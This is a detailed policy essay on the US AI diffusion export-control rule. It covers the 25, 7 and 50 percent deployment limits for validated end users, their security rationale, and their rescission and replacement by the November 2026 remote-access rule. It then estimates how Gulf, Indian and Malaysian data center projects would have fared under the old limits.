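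Brookings predicted that each UVEU would concentrate on about three large markets, such as India and Brazil, because three countries at the 7 percent limit would use most of the 25 percent allowance. Smaller countries would then have received too few chips. The prediction assumes that companies wanted to use their whole allowance, but the largest American ones were expected to stay well below 25 percent. A company with only 10 percent of its chips in Tier 2 could have spread them across any number of countries.

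The largest planned campuses would have been hard to fill under any route. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, had announced a 3-gigawatt data center campus in Gujarat. One NVEU's ceiling for 2027 would have filled about 370 megawatts, or an eighth of the campus, at the density of the large Texas site in Epoch AI's data (about 864 H100 equivalents per megawatt). Reliance could have leased space to hyperscalers, but the five largest American owners together would have filled less than 40 percent of the campus at their limits for the end of 2025. The plan may have been too ambitious even without the rule.

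Harithas expected Malaysia to be hit hardest. Malaysia's data center capacity was due to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, and nearly half of that was designed for the newest AI chips. Its full country allocation of chips would have filled only 58 megawatts at the Texas density. Harithas added that the 7 percent limit made it uncertain whether Malaysian landlords could find large enough tenants among the UVEUs. Singapore stood to lose less because a shortage of electricity already limited its growth.

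The Gulf states, which already needed licenses, would have gained an exemption for small orders and a presumption of approval up to the allocation. Harithas thought the Emirates was well placed to obtain NVEU status for its companies. G42 and its data center company Khazna planned 406 megawatts in the near term, enough for about 350,000 H100 equivalents, which was close to the 2027 ceiling for one NVEU. Their longer-term plans for 5 gigawatts across the Middle East far exceeded that ceiling.

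Patel and colleagues wrote that American hyperscalers were driving much of the growth in Brazil, and they expected those companies to become somewhat less interested in very large sites abroad. They also expected governments to lobby Washington for clearer terms, and thought Gulf governments would do this more effectively than Brazil's.

Some of the lost projects would probably have gone to Tier 1 countries. Harithas considers Australia the most likely to benefit, with about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity and several landlords experienced in building for hyperscalers.

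## Whether the limits would have served their security purpose

BIS never published a derivation of the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits. In the rule's preamble, BIS said it had based the NVEU ceilings on an extensive analysis of the clusters needed to train the largest models, but it did not explain the three percentages. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) complained that the rule's allocations were "seemingly picked from thin air." That is unfair to the NVEU ceilings but a reasonable complaint about the percentages. Their purpose has to be inferred from what officials said about the rule as a whole.

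### The official reasons

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in BIS's press release that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS also wanted to let American developers build abroad quickly and to reduce theft and diversion. It reasoned that sending chips or models outside the United States raised those risks, even to a validated company in an allied country with strong export controls. The percentages were a compromise among these aims.

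BIS also wanted the limits to allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread worldwide.

The 25 and 7 percent limits fit the concern about theft and diversion fairly well. The 50 percent limit does not, because it restricted American companies even in allied countries such as Norway, where chips would have been about as easy to steal no matter who owned them. Rhodium Group offered a better explanation, connecting the 50 percent limit with keeping the United States the center of frontier training. BIS would have called that a security purpose too, because the Export Control Reform Act treats technological leadership as a national security interest.

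### The case for limiting trusted companies

The day after the rule's release, RAND researcher Lennart Heim set out the reasoning behind it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). He describes computing power as the means by which Washington could shape the spread of AI. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects that a government can count, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them instantly. The United States also has far more influence over a chip before it leaves the country than after a foreign data center installs it.

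Companies might not protect that influence on their own. Harithas argues that each additional foreign site creates a route for diversion, and that cloud companies choose locations for economic rather than security reasons. BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. A company choosing between Texas and the Gulf for such a cluster would have compared electricity prices, financing and construction times. It would have had little reason to consider what the United States would lose if a foreign government later took control of the site.

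The limits might also have placed little burden on companies. Patel and colleagues expected the major American hyperscalers to stay well within the 25 and 50 percent limits for several years. The security benefit therefore depended on companies later wanting to move much more of their computing power abroad than they were planning to in January 2025, because limits that no company reached would not have kept any chips in the United States.

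Supporters also preferred published limits to private bargaining. In the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), Heim recalled that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had needed US government approval for their data center plans. Officials could attach conditions to such licenses without anyone else knowing. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said officials could not negotiate like this over every project. Under the rule, Microsoft could have worked out for itself how much it was allowed to build in the Emirates.

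CNAS, Egan's think tank, endorsed the rule's main security aims in April 2025 and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling (CNAS 2025). It also thought the rule's complexity had alarmed America's partners, and urged officials to match any revision to what the government could enforce.

### What the limits added to the training restriction

A UVEU already needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model outside Tier 1. If holders obeyed that condition, it alone would have achieved Sullivan's aim of keeping frontier training in the United States and allied countries. The percentage limits added a cap on the computing power companies could use abroad for other work, mainly inference, and on the hardware a host government could seize.

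The security case for limiting inference is weak as long as the American company keeps control of the site. If the company had moved its chips from Brazil to Virginia, Brazilian customers could still have used the same model over the internet, though the service would have been slightly slower and might have broken their rules on where to keep data.

The case for the limits is much stronger if the company might lose control of its data centers. The limits would have added the most protection against seizure by a host government, a risk BIS did not discuss, though it wrote about theft, diversion and misuse. Chips used to answer customers' questions can also train models. A ban on training restrains the company that agreed to it, but a government that had seized the data center would have no reason to respect it.

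At the start of 2025, Google could have put about 95,000 H100 equivalents in one Tier 2 country. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would have reached 10²⁶ operations in about a month:

10²⁶ ÷ (95,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 2.7 million seconds, or 31 days

Oracle's 21,000 would have taken about four and a half months, and the 3,500 of a neocloud with a fleet of 50,000 would have taken more than two years. A site built for inference might lack the fast internal network that a large training run needs, so a government that seized one would probably have taken longer. It would also have had to find qualified engineers, and spare parts once American suppliers stopped sending them.

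Under the 7 percent limit, a small company's data center would have been almost useless for frontier training to a government that seized it, but Google's would not have been. The limit also applied to each company separately, and the rule did not cap the total that all UVEUs could place in one country. The five largest American owners could together have put about 295,000 H100 equivalents in the Emirates at the start of 2025, and a government willing to seize one American data center might well have seized them all.

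### Seven percent of a growing fleet

Because the limits are percentages, they also allow a company more computing power abroad each time it expands at home. Seven percent of a fleet of 5 million H100 equivalents is 350,000. That is three and a half times the 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster, and more than the roughly 250,000 H100 equivalents that Oracle had installed in Abilene by September 2025. It is about three-quarters of the number at Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, which had about 460,000 by early 2026.

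The NVEU ceilings lagged about a year behind the frontier BIS expected, so each quarter's ceiling is roughly the size BIS expected for a frontier cluster one year earlier. The ceiling for the first quarter of 2026 was 120,000 H100 equivalents, which implies that BIS expected a frontier cluster of about that size in the first quarter of 2025, close to the actual size of Colossus.

| H100 equivalents | First quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
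|---|---|---|
| Frontier cluster implied by BIS's ceilings | 120,000 | 270,000 |
| NVEU ceiling in one country | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Google's 7 percent limit | 95,000 | 349,000 |
| Microsoft's 7 percent limit | 91,000 | 245,000 |
| Oracle's 7 percent limit | 21,000 | 70,000 |
| Limits of the five largest owners combined | 295,000 | 987,000 |

At the start of 2025, no company could have put a full frontier cluster in one Tier 2 country. A company would have needed a fleet of about 1.7 million (120,000 ÷ 0.07) to do so, and Google, which had the largest fleet, had about 1.36 million. Perhaps BIS chose 7 percent for this reason, though it never said so. By the end of the year, Google's limit was well above the implied frontier, even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for its fleet, which gives a limit of 298,000. Microsoft's limit was only slightly below the implied frontier.

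The percentages were therefore a poor way to hold back the largest clusters until governments understood the risks. BIS kept NVEUs a generation behind the frontier, but it would have let the largest UVEU match or pass the frontier in a single country within a year. BIS may have accepted this because it trusted American companies more, but trusting Google does not protect against a host government. BIS could have addressed that risk by limiting each holder in any one country to 7 percent of its fleet or a fixed amount, whichever was lower.

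A percentage makes more sense than a fixed cap if the purpose was to preserve an American lead. An American holder with half of its fleet at home and 7 percent in Malaysia would have had about seven times as much computing power in the United States as in Malaysia, however large the fleet. A fixed cap would have needed frequent revision and might have become far too tight within two or three years. How well the 7 percent limit would have served its purpose depends on whether one worries more about Malaysia catching up with the United States or about anyone in Malaysia obtaining 350,000 H100s.

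### Whether buyers would have turned to China

On the day the rule was released, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote that it would do nothing for American security and would weaken the country's competitiveness. He also complained that it controlled technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. BIS had largely addressed that complaint, because an existing license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers now covered Tier 2 countries worldwide.

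The more serious argument is that if American suppliers could not sell freely to most of the world, Chinese companies would make those sales instead, and countries that built their data centers around Chinese chips might stay with them for decades. The United States would then have gained security by keeping its chips at home but lost influence abroad. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* similarly argues that export controls in general lead American companies to lose market share when foreign competitors face looser rules. Opponents of the limits could also point to China itself, where American controls had given Huawei a large market with less competition from Nvidia.

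Heim replied in January 2025 that China had little to sell. He told Frazier and colleagues that Huawei's best chip on the market, the Ascend 910B, was at least four years behind Nvidia's and had worse software. Among the roughly 250 AI models with known training hardware in Epoch AI's database of about 800, he found only two trained on Huawei's chips. A colleague surveying data centers around the world had found few that used Chinese AI chips. Heim also recommended rechecking the balance every six months or year.

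Later evidence mostly supported him on quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Huawei's newer 910C has about 0.8 times the TPP of an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s. The five largest American owners could have put almost twice that in Malaysia alone at the start of the year. Huawei may have delivered more than Kessler's figure because it also had chips that TSMC had made for it through intermediaries.

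Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. They would be equivalent to roughly 480,000 H100s, about an eighth of what Google added to its fleet in 2025. China's own AI companies were short of chips. The one prominent export announcement came in May 2025, when a Malaysian deputy minister said a national AI project would use 3,000 Huawei chips. The government withdrew the statement almost immediately.

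A shortage of Chinese chips in 2025 and 2026 doesn't show what would have happened later. The country allocation covered only the years to 2027, but the three percentages had no end date. A limit that was safe while Huawei could barely supply China might have become harmful once Huawei could export hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

Buyers could also have turned away from American suppliers without choosing Chinese ones. Harithas suggests that a group of Tier 2 countries might develop a "Third Way", with AI systems somewhat behind the frontier that depended on neither the United States nor China. Egan doubted that countries would pay for real independence. She pointed out that the United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China for critical minerals without changing their supply chains much, and she thought the AI chip supply chain was even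 harder to replace. She worried more that the rule would damage trust in other American technology, which countries could replace more easily.

The argument about China was stronger against the country allocation than against the percentages. A Malaysian company that could not get a license for American chips would have had a reason to buy from Huawei, but a Malaysian bank that wanted to rent computing power could have chosen among several American companies, most of them far below their limits. None of the limits would have prevented either from running open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on American chips.

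### Smuggling and remote access

According to Heim, the rule was meant to stop smugglers from importing chips into a country neighboring China and moving them over the border, and to stop Chinese companies from using chips abroad over the internet. The percentage limits would have done little about either problem.

The public smuggling cases mostly involve trading companies, server suppliers and front companies. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that were later sent to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China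 through a company in Southeast Asia.

None of these cases accused a hyperscaler of diverting chips. Prosecutors can only bring cases they know about, but hyperscalers are probably less likely to divert chips than trading companies, which can make their profit on one shipment and close. A hyperscaler earns money from a chip for years by renting it out, keeps detailed inventories, and would risk its whole business by selling a few thousand chips illegally.

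At $25,000 each, $160 million would buy about 6,400 H100s. Four front companies could have bought that many in a year under the exemption for small orders, if they had lied successfully in their certifications. BIS would have received a notice of each large shipment and could have investigated. Even so, the exemption would probably have been a more useful route for smugglers than a guarded Microsoft data center with a yearly security audit.

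In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on diversion that described warning signs in customers' behavior and transactions, and checks that exporters could make (Akin, 2025). These signs and checks are better suited to finding a front company than a limit on the share of its chips that Microsoft could place in Malaysia.

The worldwide license requirement was more clearly connected to smuggling than the percentages were. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington imposed controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023. If Washington added Southeast Asia, smugglers might move to India or Latin America. Covering every country at once would have left them no uncontrolled country to move to, and BIS could have done this without limiting what validated companies installed in their own data centers.

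The limits could have made diversion slightly more likely. If Oracle had reached its 7 percent limit in Malaysia, a customer there might have gone to a smaller company that had an ordinary license and did not have to meet all the security conditions for UVEUs. This effect would have been small while Google and Microsoft were still below their own limits, and the country allocation would have restricted the smaller company too.

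Chinese companies could still have rented remote access to hyperscalers' chips for most purposes other than training a controlled model. The percentage limits did not distinguish between a chip in Malaysia that served ByteDance and one that served a Malaysian hospital. The Bureau of Industry and Security eventually addressed remote access in a separate rule, which it announced in its *News and Updates* on 16 November 2026.

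## From non-enforcement in 2025 to rescission in 2026

The Commerce Department abandoned the AI diffusion rule two days before exporters had to comply with it. In a press release on 13 May 2025, it called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply them, and promised a replacement. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

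### An announcement in two versions

In the web version of its press release, dated 13 May, Commerce "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version, dated 12 May, it "initiated" one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes the difference. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun making a new regulation and that the old one would remain in the code until the new one was finished.

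Section 748.15 and Supplement No. 10 therefore still described how to obtain UVEU status and what a holder had to do, but few companies had any reason to apply. The status mainly let companies avoid the worldwide license requirement, which BIS had stopped enforcing for American data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Poland. The Gulf states were an exception, because exports there had required licenses since 2023 and still did. UVEU status might have helped a company building in the Emirates if BIS had been willing to grant it under a rule it no longer enforced.

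### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS wrote in the government's spring 2025 list of planned regulations that it intended to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn the rule.

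The press had reported that the draft attached investment conditions to chip exports. BIS withdrew the draft before publishing it, so there is no official text to check those reports against or to show whether BIS planned to keep some form of UVEU status. The word "portions" leaves that possibility open.

### GAO's decision on the press release

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

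GAO answered on 12 May 2026 that Commerce did not have to submit the planned rescission to Congress because it was not yet final. GAO found that the decision not to enforce was a rule because it was final and applied to every exporter, so Commerce should have submitted it.

Commerce had argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. It relied on a federal appeals court's test for when an agency's action is final. GAO replied that the test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule. GAO had ruled similarly in January 2026 on a press statement in which the credit union regulator dropped a reporting requirement.

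The decision had little immediate effect. GAO cannot force an agency to enforce a regulation, and Pillsbury noted that BIS had not submitted the press release or indicated that it would. Congress could have tried to overturn the non-enforcement policy but would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### What a company could rely on

From May 2025 to November 2026, an American company shipping AI chips to Malaysia still legally needed a license, but BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, which is longer than a presidential term. Pillsbury also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which broadly forbids companies from selling, moving, financing or servicing items they know were part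 of an export violation.

Suppose the company brought 30,000 H100s into Malaysia in June 2025 without a license. A later administration could in theory have pursued the company until June 2030, and its lenders and repair contractors might also have worried. The company would have had a good defense because it had relied on the agency's own public announcement, and I doubt many prosecutors would have wanted to test that defense. But a bank lending hundreds of millions of dollars against those chips might have preferred to see the policy in a regulation rather than a press release.

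The three percentages did not add to this risk. A company without UVEU status could have put 20 percent of its fleet in Malaysia without breaking any geographic limit, though it might have committed an offense by shipping without a license.

The non-enforcement policy also did not cover Chinese companies. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if the company was in Singapore. The AI diffusion rule had merged this requirement into its new worldwide license requirement, and exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing both. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the older requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. The law firm Baker McKenzie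 described the position since May 2025 as effectively a return to the 2023 control. BIS added that bona fide data center operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

### What the November 2026 rule removed

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, 91 Fed. Reg. 74970), which took effect on 19 November, ended this uncertainty for new shipments. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", which can confuse anyone searching for the old term.

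The 2026 rule rescinds the worldwide license requirement, which was the main reason for UVEU status. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), lists the other deletions, including the license-free route for companies in Tier 1, the exemption for small orders and the data center part of section 748.15, which contained both UVEU and NVEU status. Supplement No. 10 therefore no longer applies to anyone.

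Gayed's account doesn't make clear whether the 2024 program for validated data centers survived. That program would be back in section 748.15 if BIS merely reversed the 2025 changes, but not if BIS deleted the whole data center program, as Gayed writes. The difference could matter to a data center in Saudi Arabia, because exporters still need licenses to ship there.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule, a license exception for companies that design and manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. That reach allows BIS to require a license for a new group of countries without first extending its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

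### The exclusion for American companies

The new rule formally restores the license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS describes these five as having an unacceptable risk of diversion. Suppliers don't need a license to ship chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided they report the shipments. Gayed writes that the first monthly reporting cycle began on 1 December 2026.

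This exclusion does part of what UVEU status was meant to do, on much easier terms:

| | UVEU status under the 2025 rule | Exclusion under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Tier 1 | United States |
| Countries covered | All outside Tier 3 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Approval | One application, then notice of new sites | None |
| Limits on quantity | 25, 7 and 50 percent of the fleet | None |
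| Reports | Twice a year, mainly by the holder | Monthly, by the supplier |

The new rule drops all three percentages. At the start of 2025, Oracle could have installed about 22,600 H100 equivalents in Malaysia before reaching 7 percent of its fleet. Under the exclusion, it could spend all of its $6.5 billion in Malaysia on chips. A new American company could open its first data center in Brazil with 10,000 H100s, whereas the 7 percent limit would have required it to own another 133,000 elsewhere.

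The rule also removes the incentive for companies to build more data centers at home so that they can build more abroad. A company at its limit in Malaysia would have needed to add about 13 H100s elsewhere for each one it added there, and it no longer has to. BIS would find it hard to restore the percentage limits using the new reports alone, because a supplier's report on chips sent to Malaysia doesn't show how many the buyer owns in Texas.

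In January 2026, BIS used a percentage in another rule, which allows licenses for some chip sales to China on the condition, among others, that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed 50 percent of that product's shipments to American customers for use in the United States. This cap applies to the seller of the chips, whereas the UVEU percentages limited where the owner could put them.

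In its summary, BIS mentions only one condition for the exclusion, which is reporting. Under the old rule, a UVEU would have needed a FedRAMP High audit, and it would also have needed permission to train a controlled model in Malaysia. The control on model weights is also gone, so an American company can apparently now train its largest model in Malaysia. In that respect the new rule is much looser, and it does little to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries, which was an aim of the Biden administration.

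In the Gulf, the exclusion is narrower than UVEU status. It applies only to the five added countries, so an American company still needs a license for chips going to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia, both of which UVEU status would have covered. Chips going to Poland, India and Switzerland no longer face a destination-based license requirement.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS describes the exclusion only for the original five, so American companies cannot assume that it would cover a country added later. A company deciding whether to build in Vietnam, for example, might reasonably ask BIS whether the exclusion would apply if Vietnam were added.

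### Companies from allied countries

Companies from allied countries have lost the equal access that UVEU status would have given them in Southeast Asia and Brazil. A Japanese company that could have deployed chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore under one authorization now needs licenses for all four, while an American competitor needs none.

In most of Europe, allied companies have gained. As a UVEU, a German company could have installed only 3,500 H100 equivalents in Poland. It can now install as many there as it can buy, without a license, unless the site falls under the separate control on Chinese customers. The division of the EU into two tiers, which had angered the European Commission and the Baltic governments, is also gone.

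Local companies in the five countries, such as a Malaysian cloud company, need a license but no longer face a national cap of 50,000 H100 equivalents. Whether they are better off depends on how generously BIS grants licenses, and it is too early to tell. They are plainly worse off than American companies building in the same countries. The exclusion of local companies also gives Malaysian landlords a reason to lease data center space to American hyperscalers, as Harithas had expected the 2025 rule to do.

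The wording of the exclusion may also allow some foreign groups to qualify. BIS refers to companies "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in, the United States." Read literally, that would include an American subsidiary of a Japanese group. BIS might object, since many foreign groups could then avoid the license requirement by buying through an American subsidiary.

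### Data centers with Chinese customers

The new rule also controls remote access, which the UVEU percentages had barely restricted. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

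BIS now applies the control to the supply of chips instead of the rental of computing power. Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Of these places, China matters most in practice. BIS reviews these applications case by case. American companies are excluded only from the five-country license requirement, so an American data center in Malaysia also needs a license if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

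Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s at Harithas's conversion rate. That is very little computing power for training. The H100s, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would need about ten and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold is so low that a Chinese developer could not easily get around the rule by renting a few thousand chips from each of several suppliers. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance their work as one system. An operator with 500 H100s for Chinese customers in each of two linked sites would exceed the limit. The firm suggests that companies comment on how BIS combines linked sites by the 19 January 2027 deadline.

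The control also covers a change of use. If a data center in Thailand starts with only Thai customers and later rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its owner or operator may need a license at that point, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable.

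BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Oracle could therefore probably keep running TikTok's recommendations for ByteDance from a foreign data center, but renting ByteDance 2,000 H100s there to run a chatbot would require a license. Under the 2025 rule, a UVEU could have rented ByteDance any number of chips within its own limits to run finished models, so the new rule is stricter for Chinese customers than the one it replaced.

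## Foreign projects since May 2025 measured against the limits

Since May 2025, American companies have planned foreign data centers without having to consider the rule's three percentage limits, so their projects offer a partial test of how tight those limits would have been. Most of the projects would have fit within them as long as the companies kept growing at home. The main exceptions are a gigawatt-scale Google site in India, which Google would have had to fill more slowly, and the Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi, whose full gigawatt would have been too much for either Oracle or G42 to own alone by 2027.

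The test is only partial because companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have in a country.

### What companies had built or planned by late 2026

Stargate UAE, the largest of the projects, is a 1-gigawatt cluster and the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus that G42 leads with American partners. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the cluster costs $30 billion and construction began in 2025. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected that year. The partners announced that G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. It is unclear who will own the chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would give G42 a fifth of the chips going to the Emirates and American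 companies the rest, which suggests that American companies will own most of the cluster's chips.

By late 2025, Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the United Arab Emirates and licenses to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. It also announced 200 megawatts of new capacity with G42's data center company, Khazna.

Most of the projects in Saudi Arabia involve Humain, a state-backed AI company. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and a developer have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. A 100-megawatt site in Riyadh was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain also plans 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi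 Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon is opening its own $5.3 billion Saudi cloud region in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

| Gulf project | Running | Under construction or licensed | Planned | Owner and operator of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Emirates | 21,500 A100 equivalents in late 2025 | 60,400 more A100 equivalents | 200 MW with Khazna | Apparently Microsoft for both |
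| Stargate UAE | None confirmed by late October 2026 | 1 GW | 4 GW more on the wider campus | Owner unclear; OpenAI and Oracle to operate |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Unclear | 100 MW on the Red Sea | 84 MW of Nvidia systems, 100 MW in Riyadh, 1.4 GW more on the Red Sea | Apparently Humain for at least some |
| Amazon, Saudi Arabia | None before the opening | Cloud region | None known | Amazon |

India has attracted the largest sums. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with a gigawatt-scale data center and the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel as partners. Two months later Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for India over four years. Amazon announced $35 billion by 2030 for all its businesses in India, including warehouses. Its cloud division had earlier promised $12.7 billion by 2030. All three companies already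 run cloud regions in India, but they did not disclose in these announcements how many AI chips those regions contain.

In Malaysia, Amazon opened a cloud region in 2024 and Microsoft in 2025. Google and Oracle have announced theirs. In Brazil, Microsoft committed $2.7 billion over three years and Amazon $1.8 billion through 2034, both in 2024, before the rule existed. The large data center TikTok plans in the Brazilian state of Ceará falls outside this test because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese and could not have held UVEU status.

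### From megawatts and dollars to H100 equivalents

The Texas site in Epoch AI's data works out to about 860 H100 equivalents per megawatt. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain's planned 84 megawatts would hold about 27,000 chips, or 321 per megawatt. If all of them were GB300s, each equivalent to 3.8 H100s, that would be about 1,220 H100 equivalents per megawatt. The figure will be higher for the systems Humain plans to install in 2027, which use Nvidia's next generation of chips.

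Most of the gap between 860 and 1,220 comes from a difference in units. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, so a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. A GB300 counts for more in TPP, which is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers. The fleet estimates use Epoch's units, so they understate the TPP of any company that owns many GB300s. Dividing the higher site estimate by such a fleet estimate therefore makes the test somewhat stricter than the rule would have been. Some announced megawatts may also include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for chips.

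If a company has announced only a budget, the calculations below assume that it spends half on chips, at $25,000 per H100 equivalent. This is rough, and the true number could easily be half or double.

The date of the fleet estimate matters even more, because Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The July 2026 figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents (12 million ÷ 0.27), a little over twice the total at the end of 2025. If the large cloud companies kept pace, their limits also doubled in those seven months.

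### Microsoft in the Emirates

An A100 has 0.315 times the TPP of an H100, so Microsoft's earlier 21,500 A100 equivalents equal about 6,800 H100 equivalents. The further 60,400 equal about 19,000, for a total of 25,800.

That depends on how Microsoft compared a GB300 with an A100. If it compared their speeds on 16-bit numbers, one GB300 counts as eight A100s and the license covers about 7,550 GB300s. Under the rule, those would have counted as about 28,700 H100 equivalents, bringing the total to 35,500.

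With a fleet of 3.5 million at the end of 2025, Microsoft would have had between 0.7 and 1.0 percent of its computing power in the Emirates. Even at the higher figure, it could have had about seven times as much there before reaching the 7 percent limit.

The 200 megawatts with Khazna would bring Microsoft much closer to the limit. At 860 to 1,220 H100 equivalents per megawatt, they would hold 172,000 to 244,000. If Microsoft owned all of them and added them to the licensed chips, it would have about 198,000 to 280,000 in the Emirates. That is 5.4 to 7.5 percent of its fleet at the end of 2025 plus the new chips, or 2.8 to 4.0 percent of a fleet of 7 million. Microsoft could therefore have completed the project under the rule, though it might have had to wait a few months for its fleet to grow.

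If G42 owned the chips in the 200 megawatts of capacity and rented them to Microsoft, Microsoft's share would fall back to about 1 percent. G42 would then have needed NVEU status, with a ceiling of 270,000 in late 2026. Either Microsoft's 200 megawatts or the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could have fit under that ceiling, but not both, because together they would hold at least 344,000.

*Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion in the region by 2030. If all $10 billion went to chips in one country, it would buy 400,000 H100 equivalents. To stay within the rule's single-country limit, Microsoft would have needed a total fleet of about 5.7 million H100 equivalents, which it may already have.

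### Who owns Stargate UAE

The rule would have treated the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE very differently depending on who owned the chips. Oracle had about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025:

| Owner of the chips | Oracle's share in the Emirates | Fleet Oracle would have needed | Chips counted toward G42's NVEU ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 15–20% | 2.5–3.5 million | None |
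| Oracle and G42, half each | 8–11% | 1.2–1.7 million | 86,000–122,000 |
| G42 | 0% | No minimum | 172,000–244,000 |

If Oracle's fleet doubled by mid-2026, Oracle could have owned half of the first phase by then, but not all of it. OpenAI owns very few chips, so it could not have taken Oracle's place as owner. As an operator, OpenAI would also have needed its own UVEU status if Oracle held the chips under that status.

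The full gigawatt cluster would hold 860,000 to 1.22 million H100 equivalents. To own it under the rule, Oracle would have needed a fleet of 12 to 17 million. G42's 2027 ceiling of 320,000 would have covered about a quarter to a third of the cluster. To build it by 2027, the partners would have had to divide the chips among several companies with separate limits, or the two governments would have had to agree on an exception.

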